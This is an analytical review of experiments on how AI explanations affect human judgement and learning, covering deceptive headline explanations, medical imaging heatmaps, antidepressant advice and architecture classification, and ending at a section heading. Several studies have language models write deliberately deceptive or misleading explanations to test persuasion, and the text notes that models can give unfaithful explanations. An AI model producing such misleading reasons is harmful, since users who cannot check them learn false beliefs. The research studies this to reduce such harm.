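Learners benefit most from advice about things they don't know, but they are also least able to check that advice. Suppose a beginner can already name 20 of 100 insects and an expert can name 90. An app names all 100 without explanations and gets 40% wrong, equally often for familiar and unfamiliar insects. If each of them catches an error only when she already knows the insect, the beginner catches 8 of the 40 errors and misses 32, while the expert catches 36 and misses 4.

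| Out of 100 insects | Beginner | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | 20 | 90 |
| App errors caught | 8 | 36 |
| New names that are right | 48 | 6 |
| New names that are wrong | 32 | 4 |

The beginner learns 48 correct names, eight times as many as the expert, but she also learns 32 wrong ones and can't tell which they are. The expert catches nine out of ten errors, but only on insects she didn't need the app for. In both cases, 40% of the new names are wrong.

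Real advice shows a similar pattern. AuntMinnie also reported on a study in which GPT-4.1 suggested possible diagnoses for brain images. The researchers wrote that the suggestions offer limited benefit in routine cases, where radiologists quickly reach a confident diagnosis. The suggestions help more in difficult cases, where radiologists have less to compare them with.

Teaching material poses the same problem, because its users are still learning the subject. A team from two South Korean hospitals used AI to produce 6,000 flashcards for trainees preparing for the specialist examination in radiology, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (*AI가 검증했는데도 오류*, 2026). Twenty radiologists and trainees reviewed 1,284 of the cards and found errors in about 1% of the material that had passed an automatic check, above the team's limit of 0.3%. If that rate held for all 6,000 cards, about 60 would contain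 errors. The reviewers found more errors when they also saw feedback from an AI. The researchers think this was because the reviewers looked again when the feedback conflicted with their own knowledge. Someone new to the subject would have no such conflict to notice.

Beginners can still catch errors if an explanation lets them use something they already know. The radiologist who made sense of a yellow patch on the tumour heatmap, for instance, found it hard to see where the tumour ended but knew about oedema. The insect volunteer could likewise check an explanation based on the number of wings, because she can count them on her first day, long before she can recognise the vein patterns an entomologist might look for.

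## When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Suppose the volunteer sees a banded insect hanging almost still in the air, and so doubts that it is a wasp. If the app shows only the label "wasp", she keeps her doubt and may look the insect up. If the app adds that wasps often hover in front of flowers before landing, she no longer has a reason to look it up and is more likely to record a wasp.

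To show that an explanation did this kind of harm, researchers have to compare people who get wrong advice with an explanation to people who get it without one. If they used people who got no advice as the comparison, they would count harm from the advice itself as harm from the explanation. Most experiments in this area do compare explained with unexplained advice, but the main ones had no post-test.

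### How a reason persuades

An explanation can give the user an argument she didn't have. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who doubts a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. She asks an AI assistant, and it answers that two steps in making vaccines, lyophilisation (a kind of freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way to separate substances), give off harmful gases. Manufacturers do use both, but there is no evidence that either produces significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who has never heard of these steps can't tell which part of the argument is true and which is false. She isn't careless if her doubt weakens, because true claims usually come with the same kind of argument.

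Fluent or detailed writing can also make a system look competent. A sentence that gives the position, size and severity of a shadow on an X-ray sounds as if someone has looked closely, even if the diagnosis is wrong. It may also make readers feel that they understand the diagnosis. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people with superficial knowledge of something complex overestimate how well they understand it.

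An explanation might persuade even people who barely read it. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people agreed to requests more often when they heard a reason, even a trivial one. If AI advice works the same way, the volunteer will check the insect less carefully just because there is text under the label.

Researchers can partly separate these accounts by varying the quality of the explanation. A bad argument should persuade people less than a good one if they weigh arguments, but almost as much if the mere presence of a reason reassures them.

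### Reasons to believe false headlines

Danry and colleagues asked 589 people in the United States to judge 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some headlines were true and some false, and everyone saw a mixture of honest and deceptive verdicts. The researchers randomly chose who would see only the verdict and who would also see an explanation for it.

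GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so the reasons supported whichever verdict they had chosen. Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements.

The table shows average belief in each condition, calculated from the published regression coefficients. An ideal user would rate true statements high and false ones low, whatever the AI's verdict.

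| Statements | Right verdict | Right verdict and reason | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself rather than the reason given for it. Without a reason, belief in false headlines averaged 2.39 after a wrong verdict and 1.68 after a right one, while belief in true headlines averaged 2.61 and 3.62, respectively. Adding a reason to a wrong verdict moved each rating a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction, so people went from believing true headlines slightly more than false ones to believing the false ones more.

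The paper's text gives larger figures for the additional effect of a reason, 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. Both are statistically significant, but they are interaction terms, which have to be added to other coefficients to get the actual change in a rating. The explanations therefore did modest harm beyond what the verdicts did.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. Deceptive explanations changed people's initial ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones did on true headlines, and by 0.29 points more on false ones. But this doesn't show that false arguments are easier to believe, because many people already leaned toward the correct answer, which left deceptive explanations more room to change their ratings. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point if the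 AI agrees with her, but can move down three if it disagrees.

The content of the explanations mattered, at least for false headlines. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source" would be a valid reason to believe the headline about vaccines, although it is false. "Vaccine factories emit greenhouse gas" would be an invalid reason, since it could be true even if the headline were false. Invalid reasons reduced the effect of deception on false headlines by 0.35 points. For true headlines, the difference between valid and invalid reasons was not significant. A poor argument may more easily make people doubt a true claim than believe a false one.

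With trivia, explanations had no significant additional effect. False statements averaged 3.48 after a wrong verdict alone and 3.47 after a wrong verdict with a reason. People may have had so little idea of the answers that they accepted the AI's verdict immediately, leaving no doubt for a reason to reduce. People in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues also accepted wrong answers without any explanation.

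People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. This may not contradict the evidence that knowledge helps people catch errors, because participants rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts, but adding an explanation had no larger effect on them than on other people.

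Deliberate deception also differs from ordinary error. An AI meant to be accurate makes many of its mistakes on difficult cases, and its explanation may express doubt or contain an inconsistency. The researchers had GPT-3 defend verdicts they knew to be wrong, then selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. They did this to test deceptive explanations at their best, so a system that errs by accident might persuade people less. A newer model might persuade them more, because current models write much better than GPT-3 did.

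At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive. They did not measure belief again, either then or on a later day. Belief ratings come closer to measuring false learning than counts of accepted advice do, because they record what people think is true. But a belief reported seconds after an argument may not last.

### Written explanations and heatmaps in medicine

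*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared forms of explanation. It tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each person saw 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heatmap and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

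Across all the X-rays, participants were about equally accurate with every form of explanation and with none. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together.

Clinicians were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong AI advice when it came with a comparatively correct written explanation than when it came with no explanation. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Advice without an explanation is the fair baseline, and the increase in agreement over it shows that these explanations misled clinicians.

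Correct information made wrong advice more convincing, perhaps because it agreed with what the user saw. For example, a written explanation might correctly describe a shadow in the lower part of a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find the shadow where the explanation puts it, and may trust the diagnosis more as a result. Correct information could also have the opposite effect, since a true fact about wasps' wings could help the volunteer reject a wrong label.

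People were less sensitive to the quality of written explanations than to the quality of heatmaps. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, because they went along with the text anyway. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Written explanations received the best average ranking, and heatmaps the worst. This fits the idea that fluent text makes an AI look competent.

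The participants took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds without one, so they weren't simply rushing. But some of the extra time must have gone into reading the explanation, and they may not have looked at the X-ray any more carefully.

Text combined with a heatmap worked best when the explanations were good for right advice and poor for wrong advice. It then made people 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation did, while text alone gave no improvement. Perhaps the heatmap gave people something to compare with the text. Hospitals can't rely on this, because nobody can ensure that an AI's explanations are poor whenever its advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues did not test participants without the AI afterwards, so it is unknown whether anyone learned to see pneumonia where there was none.

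#### Heatmaps in mammography

A more recent experiment found that heatmaps made wrong advice much less convincing. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues reported it in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the method and results. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms (breast X-rays) alone, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

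When radiologists saw the AI's rating before making a decision, they followed 65 of 180 wrong ratings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they gave their own rating first, they wrongly changed it to match the AI in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists improved most, following 41.7% of the wrong ratings they saw first without heatmaps and 20.0% with them.

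The claim in the article's full headline that AI can "make the error more persuasive" comes from a remark by Pesapane about confident algorithms, not heatmaps. Wrong ratings misled the radiologists, who made fewer such mistakes when they saw heatmaps.

Whether the heatmaps caused the improvement is less certain. They always came in the last session, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the AI once. The researchers also changed the ratings by hand. If they left the heatmaps as the AI had produced them, some may have matched the original rating better than the altered one, which could have revealed the change. An AI's own mistakes would not include this clue. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong rating were still lower with heatmaps (odds ratio 0.56), but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the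 heatmaps from that of the session they appeared in.

The only unaided session came first, so this experiment can't show whether the heatmaps prevented false learning, as they did in the brain-tumour experiment.

#### Advice on antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. The experiment is often hard to interpret because its most striking result compares wrong advice plus an explanation with no advice. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation. The table shows their scores with one.

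| What the clinician saw | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With an empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With influential features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who saw it with a wrong recommendation scored significantly lower than clinicians who saw no recommendation (0.262 vs. 0.357). Wrong recommendations without explanations also lowered the score, to 0.298, so the recommendation accounts for 0.059 of the 0.095 difference and the explanation for the other 0.036.

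The remaining 0.036 could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the score is 0.214 to 0.310 with the feature-based explanation and 0.250 to 0.345 without an explanation. The experiment shows that wrong recommendations harmed the clinicians' choices and that listing features did not protect them, but it is only weak evidence that the list increased the harm.

The empty explanation tests whether merely giving a reason persuades people. It stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, which would be true of every recommendation. Clinicians scored 0.311 with it and 0.298 without it, so there is no sign that it made wrong advice more convincing. A small effect is still possible, since each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation of this kind.

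The prescribing rules gave clinicians more information to compare with a patient's symptoms. One rule, for example, favoured sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Wrong recommendations did the least damage when they came with these rules, though the difference from giving no explanation was not statistically significant.

The researchers randomly mixed the patients without recommendations among the others, so the study had no final phase in which clinicians worked alone. They also presented each recommendation as coming from a different system, which gave the clinicians little chance to learn what kind of mistakes a particular AI makes.

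### The same information as text or as a chart

The form of an explanation can change how convincing it is even if the content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They saw facts about each student, such as grades and debts, and made a first choice, which they could change after an AI suggested an answer. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, either highlighted in the table of facts, drawn as a bar chart or written as text.

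When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time on average. Highlighting did not clearly change this rate, but bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and text explanations by 6.5. For example, if 30% of people would switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 would raise that to about 74%. The estimate for text is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22.

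The large effect of text applies to people with no previous experience of AI. For those with experience, the odds ratio was about 1.8, enough to raise a switching rate from 30% to about 44%. The next table shows how often each group followed the AI after reading its text, both when the AI was right and when the participant's first choice was right.

| Participants who saw text | Switched to a wrong answer | Switched to a right answer |
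| --- | --- | --- |
| No experience of AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Experience of AI | 36.9% | 51.1% |

The text persuaded people without experience about three times out of four, whether the advice was right or wrong. Experienced people accepted wrong advice about half as often, but they also rejected nearly half of the right advice. With bar charts, they were even worse at telling right advice from wrong, switching to 59.0% of wrong answers and 53.0% of right ones.

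Experience of AI therefore seems to have made people more sceptical without making them much better at recognising errors. Jacobs and colleagues similarly found that clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with it tended to make slightly worse choices.

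The percentages for right and wrong advice are only descriptive, since Spillner and colleagues did not test whether they differed between types of explanation. The AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, so each group had few chances to reject wrong advice. The groups also used different systems. In the first round, which included the no-explanation and highlighting groups, the researchers set the suggestions in advance and then made explanations to fit them. The bar-chart and text groups took part in a later round, with suggestions from a real statistical model. The two systems were equally accurate, but other differences between them may account for some of the apparent effect of format.

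Many participants gave the explanations little attention. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so people may have seen no need to read why. When the AI disagreed with them, participants took about twice as long over their final decision. People seem to read explanations mainly when the advice surprises them, so they may not scrutinize an explanation that confirms an error they have already made.

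*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives further evidence that explanations can make people less selective about when they rely on AI. Participants who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

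### Rejecting good ideas

Written reasons can also lead people to reject things they should accept. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes an experiment in which 228 people screened proposals for a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that looks for solutions to social problems. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written reason.

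Recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people without AI. The reasons had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. People who read them rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to the reasons "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

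The experiment predates the news report. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an April 2025 version of the paper, described the same design with 72 experts, 156 community screeners and 48 proposals on global health. By August, the paper was titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) and reported that across 3,002 decisions explanations had increased reliance on the AI "rather than strengthening human judgment". The 2026 version adds that this reliance led people to reject good proposals. These are successive accounts of one experiment, so they don't count as independent evidence.

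The AI's instructions may help explain why its rejections were so persuasive. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the researchers asked GPT-4 to recommend passing or failing each proposal and to list the criteria for failure. A screener who saw a list of failed criteria had specific objections to answer before she could disagree, while a recommendation to pass came with no comparable list.

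Errors are also harder to define here than on an X-ray, because the standard was the panel's judgement, and a proposal the panel liked might still have failed in practice. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people who saw reasons and people who didn't, because the researchers judged both by the same standard. But neither Wright nor the earlier abstracts mention a later round without AI, which could have shown whether the screeners had become harsher judges of new ideas.

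### Were the explanations worth checking?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested explanations that gave people little to check. Fok and Weld would expect such explanations to fail because people can't use them to verify the answer. A list of a student's grades and debts can't establish whether she will drop out next year, and someone who reads an invented fact about vaccine factories would have to look elsewhere to check it. On this view, researchers have shown that unverifiable reasons persuade people but have learned little about what better explanations could do.

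*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports this reply. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. These questions suit written explanations because readers can check the reasoning against the passage. People who saw explanations from a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, more than people with any other kind of help.

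So written reasons can help people follow good advice and reject bad advice in the same task. But participants who saw them still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

The reply also doesn't fully account for the chest X-rays. The clinicians could check much of the written explanations against the image, yet wrong advice was especially convincing when the explanation contained more correct information. They could confirm that a shadow was there, but they couldn't determine from that alone which disease had caused it.

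## When the advice is right but its explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation is hardest to notice when the answer is right. For example, the app might correctly label a hoverfly but give its black and yellow bands as the reason. When a field guide confirms the label, the volunteer may assume the reason is right too, because it seems to have led to the right answer.

More confirmed labels won't help her. If she photographs 20 banded hoverflies, the rules "banded insects are hoverflies" and "banded insects with one pair of wings are hoverflies" will both give the right name every time. Only an insect on which the two rules disagree, such as a wasp, can show her that the first is false. If nine out of ten banded insects in her garden are hoverflies, the first rule will give her the right name 90% of the time, and she will think she is doing well. In an orchard where half of them are wasps,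 the same rule will be right only half the time.

Spitzer and colleagues compare people in this position to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's body language. In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, *Don't be Fooled*, they note that language models can write unfaithful explanations, so the problem could become common.

### Right labels and wrong reasons for buildings

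*Don't be Fooled* tested whether people who get right answers with wrong explanations from an AI do worse once the AI is gone. The 160 participants, all from the United States, had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They first read a short description of each style, for example that Art Nouveau buildings have curving, plant-like lines and that Georgian ones are symmetrical. They earned a small bonus for each right answer.

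Each group of 40 classified six photographs without help, then twelve more under different conditions. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's label, one saw the label with a right explanation, and one saw the label with a wrong explanation. All the labels were correct. GPT-4o wrote the two- or three-sentence explanations. To get the wrong ones, the researchers told it to classify the building and then write a misleading explanation that used real elements of the image but did not fit the style. For example, it might present a feature typical of Art Deco as a sign of Art Nouveau.

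Everyone then classified six new photographs alone and described each style in their own words. In the table of results, "extra gain" is how much more a group improved from pre-test to post-test than the group without AI did.

| Support | Accuracy on the twelve photographs | Accuracy alone afterwards | Extra gain since the pre-test | Score for describing the styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
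| No AI | 60.83% | 51.25% | – | 57.20% |
| Label only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 16.7 points | 62.38% |
| Label and right explanation | 92.50% | 72.50% | 16.7 points | 60.00% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.04% | 63.33% | 14.2 points | 54.58% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations have a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task alone and their reasoning about it. They borrow the term from memory research, where it means that misleading information about an event distorts what people later remember of it. Other researchers have since repeated the conclusion. For example, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as finding that incorrect explanations impaired independent performance.

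### Did the wrong explanations do harm?

People who saw wrong explanations scored 12 points higher in the post-test than people without AI. The researchers had predicted a lower score and tested only for that, which gave a p-value of .986. A two-sided test would have given about .03. The group with wrong explanations also improved more since the pre-test than the group without AI, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .06).

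The right labels probably account for the improvement. Someone who sees twelve correctly labelled buildings can learn what each style looks like without reading an explanation. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found something similar in cancer diagnosis. The AI marked a nodule and gave the probability that it was malignant, but did not list the diagnostic features. Novices who practised with it later did better on unaided cases than novices who practised without AI. In a separate study, novices who also saw the features benefited more, so the explanations may have helped too.

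Participants who saw wrong explanations along with the labels scored 2.1 points lower on the post-test than those who saw only the labels, with a standard error of about 5.6. That result is compatible with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 9, so the experiment doesn't show that the wrong explanations did harm, but it can't rule out a large harm.

Spitzer and colleagues base their claim mainly on the difference between wrong and right explanations, which was 9.2 points, or about half a photograph out of six. They report a p-value of .085 after correcting for multiple comparisons and call it significant because they use a threshold of 10%, where most researchers would use 5%. The corrected value may also be too low. It is about twice the uncorrected value of .043, but they made three comparisons, and the standard correction would multiply by three, giving .13. They did multiply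 by three when they analysed the descriptions of the styles.

The two groups also seem to have started at different levels. People with wrong explanations improved only 2.5 points less from pre-test to post-test than people with right ones (p = .97), so the other 6.7 points of the post-test difference must have existed before anyone saw an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant differences in the pre-test and treat the groups as equal afterwards, but a non-significant difference in the pre-test can still account for most of the difference in the post-test.

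They also argue that performance fell furthest in the group with wrong explanations once the AI was gone, but most of that fall came from losing an adviser that was always right. Accuracy fell by 13.1 points more in that group than in the group without AI, and by 12.9 points more among people who had seen only labels, so wrong explanations can account for almost none of the fall.

### What people wrote about the styles

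The written descriptions give the misinformation effect better support. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only labels, a difference significant even at the usual 5% threshold (p = .046). The wrong-explanation group did not score significantly lower than people with right explanations (p = .104) or people without AI (p = .241). One would expect this pattern if the labels taught people to recognise the buildings while the explanations gave them false ideas about why the labels applied.

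The scores are hard to interpret, though. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the descriptions that participants read at the start. The group that saw no explanations scored highest, so people were probably drawing on those descriptions more than on anything the AI told them. One answer that scored 4.33 repeats several phrases from the descriptions. A lower score might mean that someone learned a false reason, or only that they remembered less of the text. Counting how many people repeated a false reason they had read would distinguish between these two possibilities, but Spitzer and colleagues report only the overall scores.

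Participants could also reopen the correct descriptions while they worked with the AI. A person who read that a building was Georgian because of its flowing, asymmetrical lines could quickly check the description and see that this was wrong. Some people may have noticed such contradictions, since the group with wrong explanations reported a higher mental workload than the group with right ones (33.6% against 28.3% of the maximum). The two groups trusted the AI about equally. Outside an experiment, users rarely have correct descriptions at hand, so wrong explanations might do more harm there.

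The experiment probably also understates the danger because participants may never have learned that the labels were right. Spitzer and colleagues describe no feedback after each photograph. In ordinary work, a correct outcome can seem to confirm the reason given for it, as it does for the volunteer with her field guide. Every explanation in the fourth group was wrong, whereas a real system mixes right and wrong explanations, which could make the wrong ones harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues suggest testing such mixtures, and longer periods of use, since their study took about 15 minutes.

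### Right predictions from a wrong rule

Baer and colleagues did give people feedback on their answers, but their experiment tested understanding of an AI rather than of a subject. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort artificial line graphs into two classes. The graphs represented nothing real, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A heatmap highlighted the part of each graph that had supposedly determined the AI's classification. Depending on the group, the highlighted part overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that had actually determined it.

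For the first 20 graphs, participants predicted the AI's classification and then saw it. For the next 20, they saw the heatmap but not the classification. People whose heatmaps had 70% or 55% overlap predicted less accurately than people with fully correct heatmaps. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Errors in the heatmap reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

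Twenty rounds of feedback helped some participants predict the AI's decisions accurately, but when asked which pattern the AI had used, they still described the wrong one. Participants' ratings of their experience with the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Users who learn from flawed explanations may therefore be poor judges of how much they have understood.

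Baer and colleagues found the mismatch between predictions and descriptions in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The heatmaps also stayed on the screen during the final 20 graphs, so nobody worked unaided. But the result shows why a post-test that records only answers can miss a false belief. The building experiment's final test, with six photographs, had the same weakness, and only the written descriptions could reveal what people thought made a building Georgian.

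### Rejecting a right answer because of its reason

A bad explanation can also do immediate harm by making people doubt good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 19 logic puzzles, along with a simulated chatbot's answers, to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of those. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong with the others. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the remaining words were all colours, when they were all names of flowers.

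Students answered fewer puzzles correctly when right advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a right one. An accuracy score picked at random from the condition with right explanations would be higher than one from the condition with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Weaker students were affected more than stronger ones, though this comparison involved only the top and bottom quarters of a group of 22. The overall drop in accuracy fits the experiment on bird identification, in which non-experts accepted correct names less often when the accompanying photographs did not match.

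Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the students erred either because a bad explanation made the advice look bad, so they rejected it, or because they were so satisfied with the explanation that they did not check the advice. The second account can't explain the errors, because the explanations supported the right answer and a satisfied student would have chosen it. The students who erred must have rejected the advice, or at least not followed it. Students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = .086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that nobody noticed anything wrong. But students who noticed a bad explanation and rejected the advice could have been just as confident in their own wrong answers.

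The same holds for the buildings. The AI's labels were all right, so every mistake in the assisted phase came from rejecting its advice. People did this on 14% of the photographs with wrong explanations and 7.5% of those with right ones. Spitzer and colleagues describe these decisions as a sign of overreliance, but rejecting right advice is underreliance.

Accuracy during the assisted phase is therefore a misleading guide to who is at risk of learning something false. A student who believes the explanation "they are all colours" gets the puzzle right but learns something false, while one who spots the error and distrusts the chatbot as a result may get the puzzle wrong without learning anything false. Cabitza and colleagues did not test the students again without the chatbot, so their experiment shows that misleading explanations can lead students to reject correct advice, but not that anyone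 learned false ideas from them.

A small study suggests the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for hospital patients. The AI recommended a dose and listed the factors behind it, such as recent blood glucose readings. Without AI, the clinicians' doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.14 units on average. The difference was 1.01 units when they saw the recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. Only the improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was clearly significant.

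For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended doses but shuffled the explanations, so that each factor was shown with another factor's influence. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians did not know about the change. He and colleagues report that the benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly among the four junior clinicians.

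The paper's text gives no numbers or significance tests for this result, and ten cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The measure of benefit also combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who chose the right dose but became less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation could score lower, even though her doubt was justified. The clinicians did not later choose doses without the AI's advice, so it is unknown whether the juniors mistook any of the shuffled reasons for real medical knowledge.

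### Reasons that nobody recognised as invented

People can also ignore an AI's advice without noticing that its reasons are made up. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics of ten songs, heard 20 seconds of each and guessed. They then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were right, and could change their guesses.

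Half of the participants also saw a written explanation, which was baseless whether the prediction was right or wrong. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why the song would win or lose.

The explanations made no clear difference to people's choices. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer 8% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, both groups switched 11% of the time. Only 17 of the 80 people ever changed a guess, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People may trust their own ears about music. They switched far more often in Spillner and colleagues' later study of student dropout.

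Participants knew that the AI had access only to the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Yet some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, which the AI could not have known. No participant pointed this out. Of the 23 who answered questions about the explanations, one thought the AI had used the melody and another thought it had used the instruments. Most found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, although several added that the AI had too little information to make good predictions. Only one person noticed that explanations contradicted each other.

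Participants who saw the explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire and the difference was not significant. The answers about plausibility are more informative, because participants had the facts to recognise some of the explanations as inventions but still judged them by how reasonable they sounded. They would have had even less reason to re-examine an explanation if the prediction had also been right.

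### Audits that score only the answers

Before a hospital or a company adopts an AI, it usually wants to know how often the AI's answers are right. Testing only the answers doesn't measure how often the explanations are right, and as accuracy rises, more of the false explanations may come with right answers, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose the insect app gives a false reason for 30 out of every 100 insects, equally often for right and wrong names. If 60% of the names are right, 18 of the 30 false reasons come with a right name. If an update raises accuracy to 95% but doesn't change how often the reasons are false, 28 or 29 of them do. The volunteer reads as many false reasons as before, but almost all of them now come with names that a field guide will confirm.

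A better app might also give better reasons, but someone has to check. He and colleagues checked the explanations their insulin system gave in 40 cases. Three endocrinologists judged each item in the explanations, and counted it as fully correct only if it named a relevant factor and gave the right direction and size for its influence on the dose. In the first version, 52.5% of the items were fully correct. In the final version, after the researchers had built medical knowledge into the method that produces the explanations, 74.3% were. The change did not affect the model that recommends the doses, so an audit of the doses would have given both versions the same score.

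How many items count as correct also depends on the standard. The loosest standard required only that the factor be relevant, and 89.8% of the items in the first version already met it. Many of the faults were in the direction or size of the factor's influence. A junior doctor who reads that a high glucose reading is a reason to give less insulin has learned something false about a relevant factor, and a reviewer who only skims the list of factors would miss the error.

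Auditors who want to protect users from false learning therefore have to examine the reasons behind right answers too. At 95% accuracy, investigating only the app's errors would uncover one or two of its 30 false reasons. If auditors also test users without the AI, they need cases where the false reason and the true one lead to different answers. For example, someone who believes that every banded insect is a hoverfly would get a perfect score on a test that contained only hoverflies.

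An explanation can agree with expert knowledge and still misrepresent how the AI works. He and colleagues improved their explanations partly by preventing them from showing influences that contradict medical knowledge. This makes the explanations safer to learn from, but if the dose model responded to a patient's glucose in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from the doctor who needed to see it. Auditors therefore have to check separately whether an explanation is correct about the patient and whether it accurately describes the AI.

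## Designs that help users learn instead of copying

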